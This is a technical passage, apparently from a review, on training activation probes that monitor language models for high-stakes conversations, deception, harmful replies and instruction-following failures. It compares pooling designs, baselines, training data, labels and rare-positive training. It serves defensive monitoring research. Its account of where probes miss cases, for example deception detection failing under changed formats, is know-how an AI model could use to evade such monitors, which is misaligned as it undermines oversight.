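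The differences in AUROC are small, but the mean probe also beat the attention probe when compared at the same false positive rate. Guan and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless replies in a calibration set. On the test set, both probes flagged 3.9% of harmless replies, so their true positive rates can be compared directly. The mean probe caught 89.6% of harmful replies and the attention probe caught 85.5%, possibly because a harmful reply tends to stay harmful from sentence to sentence, so averaging loses little. The last token may have done well here because these probes used layer 48 of the model's 64.

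### The number of heads

Most of these comparisons used a single head, including those by McKenzie and colleagues and in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, *Probing and Steering* and *ReLope*. EleutherAI's results suggest that single-head comparisons may understate what attention can do. Its eight-head probe beat the mean probe on most datasets in the first collection, while its single-head probe won on some and lost on others. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. EleutherAI shows the results as scatter plots of accuracy, without average margins.

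The single-head result is a little surprising because EleutherAI started every query at zero, so each attention probe began as a mean probe and could have stayed one. Single-head probes still had mixed results, even against mean probes trained with the same optimiser and on test texts from the same datasets as the training texts. Learning to reweight tokens can therefore hurt even on matched data. On Neurons in a Haystack, a single head was enough to beat the mean, but even eight heads didn't clearly beat the last token. An attention probe with a large enough position bias could have matched the last-token probe, but training didn't reliably produce that solution.

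Extra heads seem to stop helping beyond a certain number. Kramár and colleagues compared ten heads with twenty on short academic datasets, using probes in which each head takes its highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average. Both versions had a median AUROC of 0.979. Two related designs, which average over short windows of tokens, did slightly worse with twenty heads than with ten. Kramár and colleagues didn't vary the number of heads in the ordinary attention probe, so the limit for that design could be different.

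Each new head also adds two vectors to fit. McKenzie and colleagues found that even a single-head attention probe needed about 100 training examples before it outperformed mean pooling, and a shortage of dangerous examples makes it even harder to learn which tokens to weight.

### How well the baseline was trained

A mean probe can lose to an attention probe because it was trained badly. EleutherAI trained the mean probe with two optimisers, AdamW and L-BFGS. AdamW, the standard choice for neural networks, adjusts the weights in many steps, scaling each step according to recent gradients. L-BFGS also estimates how the slope of the loss is changing, which lets it reach the minimum of a convex loss quickly.

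The mean probes did better with L-BFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW-trained mean probe on every dataset, but beat the L-BFGS-trained one only on most. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so both optimisers should reach nearly the same solution if they run for long enough with equivalent settings. AdamW probably stopped too early or had unsuitable settings, so some of attention's apparent advantage came from how the mean probe was trained.

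The same problem affects results that Kramár and colleagues published alongside their work on Gemini. They tested probes on Gemma-2 9B, using short classification datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news topics. They trained every design with 100 random seeds and took the median. In their table of nine datasets, the ten-head attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.815 for their own mean-pooling linear probe.

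That linear probe isn't a fair baseline. Kramár and colleagues say they tuned their training setup for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many parameters, so they used the logistic regression results from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as their reference. Those results have a median of 0.951, which reduces attention's advantage from 0.169 to 0.032. The appendix text gives slightly lower medians, 0.975 for attention and 0.944 for logistic regression, but nearly the same gap.

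Much of the remaining advantage comes from Commonsense Morality, a dataset about everyday ethical judgements, where the attention probe scored 0.94 and logistic regression scored 0.83. The two methods tied on two of the nine datasets. The average gap over all nine is 0.028, and it falls to about 0.02 without Commonsense Morality.

Pooling may not explain all of that either, because this attention probe also has an MLP before pooling. Kramár and colleagues suggest the MLP may be why they scored higher on Commonsense Morality than the earlier work. The logistic regression probably used only the last token, like the ordinary probes in that earlier study, so we can't treat it as a well-trained mean probe.

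The results on the news datasets suggest how such a probe might do. Even the badly tuned linear probe scored 0.97 on all three news topics, compared with 0.98 for attention, and it beat the logistic regression on two. We would expect averaging to work here because a news story's topic usually shows throughout the text. But on a dataset about virtue ethics, the same linear probe scored 0.67, while the logistic regression scored 0.99.

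The baseline also affects how much architecture appears to matter relative to random seed. Kramár and colleagues report that architecture matters about ten times as much on these datasets. The gap between the best and worst architectures was 0.109 AUROC, while picking the best of 100 seeds raised AUROC by 0.011 on average. But the worst architecture was the badly tuned linear probe. With logistic regression as the baseline, the gap is 0.032, so architecture matters about three times as much as the seed.

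### Matched and unmatched test data

*Probing and Steering* gives the most direct evidence on whether learned pooling generalises to new data. It trained last-token, mean and attention probes on the same examples of three behaviours, then tested each on held-out examples and on at least one outside dataset. The table shows the AUROC of the logistic regression probes.

| Behaviour and test set | Relation to training data | Last token | Mean | Attention |
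|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, held-out texts | Same source | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| High stakes, Anthropic HH-RLHF | Real conversations instead of synthetic messages | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Deception, held-out texts | Same source | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, AI Liar | New scenarios, similar construction | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | The lie is in the words of the reply | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
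| Sycophancy, held-out replies | Same source | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | New subject, same format | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The attention probe equals or beats the mean probe on all five test sets that resemble the training data in source or format, but does worse on the two that differ most. In the deception training data, an honest and a deceptive example contain the same reply, and only the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) differs. AI Liar works the same way. In Roleplaying, the instructions are the same and the replies differ, so the useful tokens may be in different places. An attention probe that has learned which tokens to weight in one format may weight the wrong ones in another. A mean probe avoids this problem because it weights all tokens equally.

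Some of these differences are uncertain. AI Liar has only 54 examples, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean and attention probes overlap on both AI Liar and Roleplaying. On Anthropic HH-RLHF, the ranking also depends on the measure. The attention probe has the lower AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches 7.3% of high-stakes conversations and the mean probe catches 5.1%, both too few to be much use for monitoring.

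The probes differed in more than pooling. *Probing and Steering* rescaled the activations for the mean and last-token probes and applied a strong penalty on large weights, while the attention probe had a different optimiser and penalty. A strong penalty can help a classifier on unfamiliar data by stopping it from relying heavily on details of the training set, so the penalty could explain some of the mean probe's advantage on Anthropic HH-RLHF and Roleplaying.

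*ReLope* offers some independent support. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention beat the last-token probe by an average of 0.019 when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, but by only 0.006 when the probes were trained on four benchmarks and tested on a fifth. Attention was more robust to image damage. Noise, blur and compression lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.027, compared with 0.053 for the last-token probe. This is a different test from moving to a new benchmark, because damaging an image doesn't change the question or its format.

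*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* is an exception. Its probes were also trained on synthetic messages and tested on outside datasets, including Anthropic HH-RLHF, but attention still beat the mean by 0.038 on average. The two studies used different models, layers and training settings, and *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* averaged over medical notes and tool use as well as conversations. A mismatch between training and test data therefore makes attention's advantage less reliable but doesn't always remove it.

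Other choices can matter more than the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an AUROC of about 0.96 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, while the one in *Probing and Steering* had 0.755. *Probing and Steering* suggests that the most plausible cause is the size of the monitored model, since it used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. But it also cites McKenzie and colleagues' test of model size, in which the same probe went from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion, a much smaller change than the gap of about 0.2 between the two papers' results.

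The probes also differed in which tokens they could use. *Probing and Steering* excluded the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, because they were the same in both classes. These tokens made up 53% of its training texts. Their activations can still carry information about the words before them, so removing them may have made the probe less accurate. Nobody has tested this separately, but a builder could do so with little compute by training mean and attention probes on the same stored activations, with and without the template, and comparing all four on texts from the service they will monitor.

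## Building the training set

A probe learns whatever separates the dangerous texts from the harmless ones in its training set, even if that has nothing to do with danger. If every dangerous example is long and every harmless one is short, a probe that only measures length will fit the training data perfectly. Labelled examples of dangerous conversations are scarce, so builders usually use a language model to write them. They can then generate as many texts as they want, but patterns in the model's writing can introduce accidental differences between the two classes.

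### Generating paired messages

McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages directly. These messages relied too much on specific words to convey the stakes, so a probe could have learned to detect only those words. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about them.

GPT-4o wrote the situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each request specified a topic, a type of user and an "impact factor", meaning the way the stakes should differ. The appendix lists 44 topics (from pets to military and espionage), 14 types of user and 17 impact factors. One request asked for a pair about the environment, involving teachers and students, with stakes that depended on permanent harm. In the high-stakes situation, a class cleaning a beach discovers that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea. In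 the low-stakes one, a class is losing interest in its compost bin. The prompt also asked for situations of similar length, so that length wouldn't predict the label.

GPT-4o then turned each pair of situations into a pair of messages. The prompt specified the same tone, language, style and approximate length for both messages, and instructed GPT-4o to make them as similar as their situations allowed. In the environmental example, one message is a question about how a coastal community can gather evidence against the plant before the damage becomes irreversible. The other is a question about how an anxious teacher can get students interested in composting again. The finished set has 8,000 messages.

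| Property | Number of messages |
|---|---|
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Style | Third-person statement 1,924; a character's perspective 1,680; question 1,518; response to a situation 1,501; prompt to a language model 1,377 |
| Approximate length | 20 words 2,940; 50 words 2,359; 100 words 1,664; 200 words 1,037 |

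Pairing works because a property that both messages share can't predict which one is high-stakes. It seems to have worked for the properties in the table. When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one tone, language, length or style and tested them on the others, accuracy did not change significantly.

But pairing holds constant only the features that the prompt specifies. The two environmental messages still differ in subject, and only one contains words like "illegal" and "irreversible". The mix of messages also differs from what a chatbot receives. About two thirds have roughly 50 words or fewer, and only 36% of all the messages are questions or prompts. The rest are statements and reactions that few people would type into a chatbot.

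### Filtering by stakes and confidence

GPT-4o then gave each message a short reason, a stakes score and a confidence score, with both scores from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if the stakes score was 1 to 3 and high-stakes if it was 8 to 10. One dropped message is an argument for disclosing an error for the sake of integrity, but it doesn't specify the error, which could be a typing mistake or a surgical one.

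This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes every borderline case. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test datasets in the same way, so the published results describe how well the probes separate clear cases. (Their appendix gives the confidence cut-off for the test data as 6 in one place and 8 in another.) A deployed probe also has to score the messages that GPT-4o would have rated 4 to 7, and it will probably do worse overall.

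### Removing giveaway words

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". If such a classifier can predict the labels, a probe might also succeed by detecting particular words rather than the stakes of the situation. McKenzie and colleagues trained one on their messages, and it was 88.9% accurate. The words that most strongly predicted high stakes included "safety", "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency", while those for low stakes included "minor", "minimal", "delightful" and "whiskers".

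The paper and the forum summary describe the next step differently. In the paper, McKenzie and colleagues report that they looked at the classifier's most important words and removed the messages that contained the worst of them. In the forum summary, they write that they removed the messages about which the classifier was most confident. The second method would also catch messages in which no single word is decisive but many weak clues add up. Neither account gives the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

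Removing every predictive word would be a mistake. "Crisis" is legitimate evidence because crises are more likely to be high-stakes than ordinary situations. But "whiskers" is presumably predictive because GPT-4o wrote many low-stakes messages about cats.

McKenzie and colleagues report that some misleading words still affected the finished probes. Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a message with a high-stakes context, even though "minor" was on the classifier's list. In their hand-written tests, "emergency" could still cause a false alarm.

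This is less surprising given that deleting messages removes the examples that taught the probe to rely on "minor" without adding any that would teach it to ignore the word. The language model probably represents "minor" much like "small" or "slight", so a probe that learned from those words may treat "minor" the same way. A more direct remedy would be to add counterexamples, such as high-stakes messages that contain "minor" and low-stakes messages that contain "emergency".

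### Who decides what is high-stakes

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training messages, and it also labelled the test data. If it consistently misjudges some kind of situation, the probe learns the mistake and is marked correct for repeating it on the test data.

To check the labels, McKenzie and colleagues had their main contributors rate 20 texts from each of the six test datasets on the same 1-to-10 scale. Two people rated each text. The table shows how often two ratings fell on the same side of a threshold of 5.

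| Dataset | Two people agree | A person and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|
| MT Samples | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Mental Health | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| ToolACE | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| MTS Dialog | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Aya Redteaming | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Overall | 77.6% | 86.7% |

People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other, and a simple model gives almost the same numbers. Suppose GPT-4o is always right and each person independently mislabels 13.3% of the texts. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with GPT-4o being close to a shared consensus, but they don't prove it, because the samples are small and the 95% confidence intervals for the two overall agreement rates overlap.

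The check is also easier than it looks, because the texts had already passed the filter for clear, confident cases and the raters had designed the study. They rated only test texts, so the check doesn't directly cover the labels on the 8,000 training messages. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where many texts require cultural knowledge.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that the labels are still useful because they agree with human ratings and correlate with some dangerous behaviours that earlier researchers had identified independently. The agreement is the better argument, because the correlation with deception was inconsistent. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that probes do worse on datasets where the concept is ambiguous. But unreliable labels probably don't explain their results on Mental Health, where people agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time and the probes still did worse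 than nearly all the language-model classifiers.

Using a different source for some of the labels would reduce the risk of shared mistakes. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label their short attacks and short hard negatives. Expert labelling costs more and can still leave errors. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled test examples account for some of their probes' apparent failures.

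### Choosing the harmless texts

The harmless examples determine what the probe learns not to flag, though builders tend to focus on the dangerous ones. If the dangerous texts are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe can separate them just by detecting the topic of computer security, and it would then flag security engineers' legitimate requests. If the harmless texts are all about legitimate security work, the probe has no examples of the everyday requests that make up most of its traffic, so its scores on them are unpredictable.

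Kramár and colleagues used both kinds. Their ordinary traffic combines data from Gemini's later training stages with real coding and chat requests, from which they removed personal information. The training requests came from one Google product and the test requests from another, so the test also measures whether the probe works on a different group of users.

Their short hard negatives include requests to review code for vulnerabilities and questions from people on educational security platforms. They also made multi-turn hard negatives by joining single-turn conversations. These resemble attacks in which malicious intent emerges gradually, but the conversations never become malicious. Without such examples, a probe might learn to flag any long conversation about security.

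The two kinds of harmless text produce very different false positive rates. The standard attention probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 10.1% of short hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, also had a much higher rate on hard negatives (14.1%, against 0.3% on ordinary prompts). An average of the two rates would depend mostly on how many of each kind the test contained, so builders should report them separately. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of the rate on hard negatives, because they considered occasional false positives on hard negatives acceptable.

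The low-stakes messages from McKenzie and colleagues have some of the benefits of hard negatives, since each matches a high-stakes message in topic and tone. But the set contains no ordinary traffic.

### How many kinds of text a probe needs

Someone building a training set on a fixed budget can generate many examples of a few kinds of conversation or a few examples of many kinds. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this trade-off for probes that detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

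The study used 14 test datasets, each with a different kind of conversation. Four covered high-stakes conversations and came from McKenzie and colleagues, four covered harmful replies, and six covered instruction-following. Each instruction-following dataset contained a different type of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or answering from an out-of-date document. In most of the datasets about replies, each user message appeared once with a good reply and once with a bad one, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

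Four language models wrote 600 conversations per target under each of two prompts. The general prompt gave only a definition and an example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test datasets. Checkervarty then trained softmax probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open Google model. The training sets ranged from 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for each size.

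With the detailed prompt, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 reduced the AUROC by at most 0.024 for high stakes and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction-following, it reduced the AUROC by 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model wrote the conversations.

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. When n = m, the fraction is one half, so m is the number of examples that achieves half of the total gain. The median m was 22 for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

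This may be because instruction-following is harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes on each kind of conversation alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture with each kind left out in turn. The table shows medians for the generated conversations, with the figures for real conversations in brackets. The last column is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

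| Target | m, own kind only | m, full mixture | Share of gain without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful replies | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction-following | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

Instruction-following differs from the other targets mainly in that a probe learns less about one kind of example from the others. A probe that has learned about high stakes from doctor–patient conversations can apply most of it to tool use, but a probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals did little better than chance on the other instruction failures. The number of examples needed of a single kind is only slightly higher for instruction-following than for the other targets. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other targets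 to weaker transfer between kinds on generated data, and 66% on real data, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A builder can estimate the effect before seeing any real traffic. List the K kinds of conversation that the target covers, generate some examples of each, train a probe on one kind at a time, and measure its AUROC, T, on the rest. The full mixture then needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

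times as many examples as one kind does. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and R is 1. If a probe trained on one kind is only guessing on the others, T is 0.5 and R is K. For the real instruction-following data, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give R = 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 datasets with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with generated data, so it is useful for a rough budget and little more.

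The generation prompt can matter more than the number of examples. For high stakes, switching from the general prompt to the detailed one raised the AUROC at 590 examples by 0.03 to 0.11. With the detailed prompt, going from 80 to 590 examples added at most 0.024. For harmful replies, switching prompts added at most 0.03. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 or higher, while those trained on generated ones levelled off at medians between 0.84 and 0.96, so more generated examples don't close the gap. Having a language model write the generation prompt after seeing some real examples raised this plateau by up to 0.23. Filters for wording and text shape made no difference, which is some evidence that a bag-of-words step won't help much.

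These results suggest that McKenzie and colleagues could have used far fewer than 8,000 messages, but the evidence has several limits. Checkervarty tested only one pooling rule, and an attention probe has twice as many parameters to learn. Checkervarty also measured AUROC, which can level off while detection at low false positive rates is still improving. The probes weren't trained purely on synthetic data, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training using real labelled examples from the same sources as the tests (1,908 of them for high stakes). The fitted values of m are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rose at all.

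### On-policy and off-policy replies

A probe that monitors a model's replies needs example replies to train on, and it may matter who wrote them. On-policy replies are generated by the monitored model itself in the normal way. Off-policy replies come from another source, such as a person, a template or another model. To get activations for an off-policy reply, the builder feeds the text through the monitored model as though the model had written it. The distinction doesn't apply to user messages, which the monitored model never writes.

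A well-behaved model rarely produces the replies that a builder most wants to detect, but off-policy data can supply them. However, reading a lie may produce different activations from telling one. If a builder pastes another model's lie into the conversation, the activations may reflect the monitored model recognising a false statement. A probe trained on those activations could then miss cases where the model itself is planning to deceive the user.

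Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly between behaviours, and that it matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather than by its surface form. This fits the concern about lies, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, whereas the text alone shows whether a reply is a list. They also concluded that a probe may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain, so on-policy replies wouldn't remove the need for diverse data.

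Harmful content seems closer to the surface-form end. Guan and colleagues trained probes on replies from a public dataset, and the probes still worked well on replies that the monitored model wrote. Checkervarty's results can't settle the question for instruction-following, because the test replies came from existing datasets, templates and specially constructed pairs.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) measured the benefit of on-policy data for a related tool. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and part of its training is to predict nearby text from them. Replacing web text with reasoning the monitored model had written raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. The paper attributes the gain to activations containing more information about text the model is producing than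 about text it is reading. However, the replacement also changed the type of text from web pages to step-by-step reasoning, which could account for some of the gain.

For a reply probe, the safest approach is to collect at least a test set of on-policy replies, even if there are too few for training. The builder can then measure how much worse the probe performs when trained on off-policy replies. On-policy examples of rare behaviours are hard to collect, and the next section covers training with only a few dangerous examples.

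### A checklist for a training set

- **Simple differences.** Train a classifier on word counts and text length alone. If it does nearly as well as the probe on outside data, the probe may have learned little else.
- **Counterexamples.** For each word that strongly predicts one class, look for examples of it in the other class, and write some if there are none.
- **Labels.** Have people label a sample that includes borderline cases, and don't let one model label both the training and test data without an independent check.
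- **Harmless texts.** Include ordinary traffic from the service as well as hard negatives, and measure false alarms on each separately.
- **Coverage.** List the kinds of conversation the probe will meet, and test how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others.
- **Source of the replies.** If the probe will monitor replies, find out how many of the examples the monitored model wrote itself.
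- **Duplicates.** Search for training texts hidden inside longer test texts. When Kramár and colleagues checked their 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 matched short attacks from the training data, which left 436 for a clean test.

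## Training when dangerous examples are rare

A language model can write thousands of training texts, but an operator may have fewer than ten real examples of the behaviour it most wants to catch. Harmless examples are plentiful because they make up nearly all of the traffic. A shortage of dangerous examples hurts an attention probe more than a mean probe, because the attention probe also has to learn how much weight to give each token.

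### How the query and the value learn

We can see the difference by working out how a single training example changes the two vectors. Let y be the label, 1 or 0, and let p be the probe's output. The cross-entropy loss changes with the total f at the rate p − y, so the chain rule gives these gradients:

- for the value v: (p − y) Σ_s α_s x_s
- for the query q: (p − y) Σ_s α_s (v · x_s − f) x_s

The optimiser moves each vector against its gradient. If the query starts at zero, every α_s is 1/S, and the value's gradient is (p − y) x̄, where x̄ is the text's average activation. A mean probe's weights would get exactly the same gradient. The query's gradient becomes

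(p − y) C v, where C = (1/S) Σ_s (x_s − x̄)(x_s − x̄)ᵀ.

C is the covariance matrix of the text's activations, which measures how the activations vary across tokens. Since the formula contains v, each update to the query depends on the current value vector. If v starts at zero, the query doesn't change on the first step, and if v starts at random, the first update is as likely to point away from the informative tokens as towards them.

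*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model with a near-zero initial query, the value partly aligns with the signal on the first gradient step and the query aligns on the second. The query's alignment improves with the number of samples. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) also finds that a few steps can be enough in a simplified model. The number of samples required depends on the activation's length, the number of tokens and the share of tokens that matter.

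To see the effect of rare positives (examples of the class the probe should detect), we can average the pushes over a training set. Suppose v is still small, and b has adjusted so that every text scores π, the share of training examples that are positive. The average pushes are then

- on the value: π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀)
- on the query: π(1 − π)(C₁ − C₀) v

where m₁ and C₁ are the averages of x̄ and C over the positives, and m₀ and C₀ are the averages over the negatives. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 in a balanced set. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.0056, about 44 times smaller.

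AdamW scales its steps, which largely cancels that factor but can't remove the noise, because m₁ and C₁ are still averages over ten texts however many negatives there are. Only the error in m₁ affects a mean probe, while the query is affected by both the error in C₁ and the error that m₁ introduces into v.

### Ten positives and 1,750 negatives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim trained probes on between 1 and 150 positive examples. Earlier low-data studies had mostly reduced the numbers of positive and negative examples together. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets, which had as many negatives as positives, with imbalanced sets, which had all the available negatives.

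They used two tasks. The first was detecting spam in the Enron email collection from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives. The second was detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, with 340 negatives. MASK is a benchmark that uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then a prompt that pressures it to say something else. In both tasks, they kept only examples where the model seemed to know the right answer, so that the probes would detect spam or dishonesty rather than the model's mistakes.

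They compared thirteen probe designs. Twelve combined one of four fixed pooling rules (mean, maximum, last token and softmax) with one of three classifiers:

- a linear probe;
- a linear probe on the 1,024 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the classes;
- a cosine probe, which has no trained weights and measures whether a text's activation points more towards the average positive or the average negative.

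The thirteenth was a single-head attention probe. The table shows how much training on the imbalanced sets improved results over training on the balanced ones, averaged over the five designs with the highest AUROC. The last row is for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test set | AUROC, 1–10 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 50–150 positives |
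|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped on familiar data. This isn't very surprising, since a balanced set with three positives has only six examples. The gain in AUROC nearly disappeared with 50 positives. On text messages, the extra negatives reduced the TPR at both sizes, perhaps because the probes had learned in detail what an ordinary email looks like. If so, a monitor's negatives should come from the service it will run on.

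The attention probe didn't get this benefit on the emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim report that it had a lower AUROC with imbalanced training, but often a high TPR with balanced training. They suggest that the large number of negative examples overwhelmed it.

The attention probe's poor result could also come from an unweighted loss rather than from attention itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weights for the linear and autoencoder probes but list none for the attention probe. Class weights multiply the loss on each example so that both classes count equally in total. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 175 negatives.

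They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and TPR at 1% FPR by 0.104 for the five best designs, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. At ten or twenty times the original number, the probes generally got worse, apparently because they had started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. The autoencoder probes, however, kept improving. On manual inspection, some of the generated emails were very similar, even though the procedure rejected exact duplicates.

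In a further experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models usually needed fewer positive examples. This is encouraging for monitoring frontier models, although on text messages, probes on some smaller models did better than those on larger ones.

The word "reliable" in the paper's title applies only to these two tasks. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a probe that detects spam may not detect subtle misbehaviour. They also tested only one layer per model.

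### When attention loses to the mean

Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos found a bigger problem for attention probes in an appendix to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They had six models answer prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to label each reply safe or unsafe. Each probe had 600 training examples. Depending on the model and dataset, 2% to 12% of the replies were unsafe, so a training set contained roughly 12 to 73 unsafe replies.

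Their probes describe each token by the angles between its activations and those of 600 fixed "anchor" examples, rather than by the raw activations. The anchors are the same for every model, so a probe can be moved from one model to another.

On these features, the attention probe did much worse than a linear probe with mean pooling, both on the model it was trained on and on other models. Class weights helped the attention probe substantially but didn't close the gap. Increasing the weight decay, which shrinks the probe's weights a little at every step, improved it a little further. Class weights didn't help the mean-pooling probe overall. On the model it was trained on, they changed its AUROC by +0.004 on BeaverTails and −0.002 on Toxic-chat. On other models, they lowered it by 0.021 and 0.009, respectively.

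In ordinary logistic regression, if the model fits the data well, class weights mostly change the bias b, which shifts every score equally and leaves the order unchanged. In an attention probe, they also change how strongly the rare class influences the query early in training, which explains the difference. Bakker and Louizos give a similar explanation: if evidence from the minority class is rare, training does little to make the pooling rule weight the tokens that contain it.

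Small batches make this worse. Bakker and Louizos trained their attention probes on 64 examples at a time. With 12 positives among 600 examples, about a quarter of the batches would contain no positives, and a step on such a batch can only train the probe to lower its scores.

But rarity alone doesn't explain the result. Bakker and Louizos also trained attention probes on ordinary activations for the same monitoring task, and these came close to the mean in both AUROC and TPR at low false positive rates. The failure depends on combining attention with the angle features. One possible cause is that angles to fixed examples vary less from token to token than raw activations do. The query's gradient depends on how much the tokens within a text differ, so less variation would give the query less to learn from. This is a guess, and Bakker and Louizos leave the cause open.

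On BeaverTails, the attention probe with class weights nearly matched the mean-pooling probe on short replies but did much worse on long ones. The dilution argument for attention predicts the opposite. The result is consistent with a poorly trained query, since each token has less effect on the query's gradient in a long reply.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, imbalanced training without class weights hurt attention probes more than other probes. The encouraging results in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* are averages over the five best designs, so they don't show that attention works with ten positives. The poor results from Bakker and Louizos mostly concern an unusual kind of input. Neither study compares attention with the mean on raw activations when both use class weights and only a few dangerous examples are available. That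 comparison would be the most useful to someone building a probe.

### How many examples attention needs

McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of their synthetic training set and trained each probe to convergence. The mean probe did best on the smallest sets, and the attention and softmax probes needed about 100 examples to overtake it. The high-stakes and low-stakes classes shrank together, so 100 examples would include about 50 high-stakes ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the probes perform when trained on 10 high-stakes examples and thousands of low-stakes ones.

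The softmax probe was also slow to overtake the mean probe, even though it has no query and learns no more parameters, so the attention probe's extra parameters can't be the whole explanation. The softmax probe uses each token's score twice, as the prediction for that token and to set the token's weight. If the scores are poor, it gives the most weight to the wrong tokens, whereas averaging lets many small errors cancel out. An attention probe has a similar weakness, because its query learns from a value vector that may still be poor.

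Anyone training a probe on fewer than 100 examples should therefore start with a mean probe. That threshold comes from one model and one set of synthetic texts, so it is only a rough guide.

### Adding examples from deployment

A builder can also train a probe on plentiful synthetic data and then adjust it with a few real examples. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with attention and softmax probes. After the initial training, they trained the probes for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on real examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, from the development portions of their outside datasets.

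Training on 32 real examples improved the probes that had started from synthetic data, and with more examples they overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B classifier that had previously beaten them. McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on the real examples alone. These did much worse when real examples were scarce, and were still worse with 256. This makes sense given how the query learns, since a probe that already has a good value vector and a good query needs only small corrections.

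Mixing the real and synthetic examples from the start worked slightly less well than fine-tuning on the real ones afterwards, even though McKenzie and colleagues included each real example five times in the mix. With 32 real examples, those copies make up only about 2% of a training set with 8,000 synthetic messages. Fine-tuning on the real examples separately avoids this imbalance.

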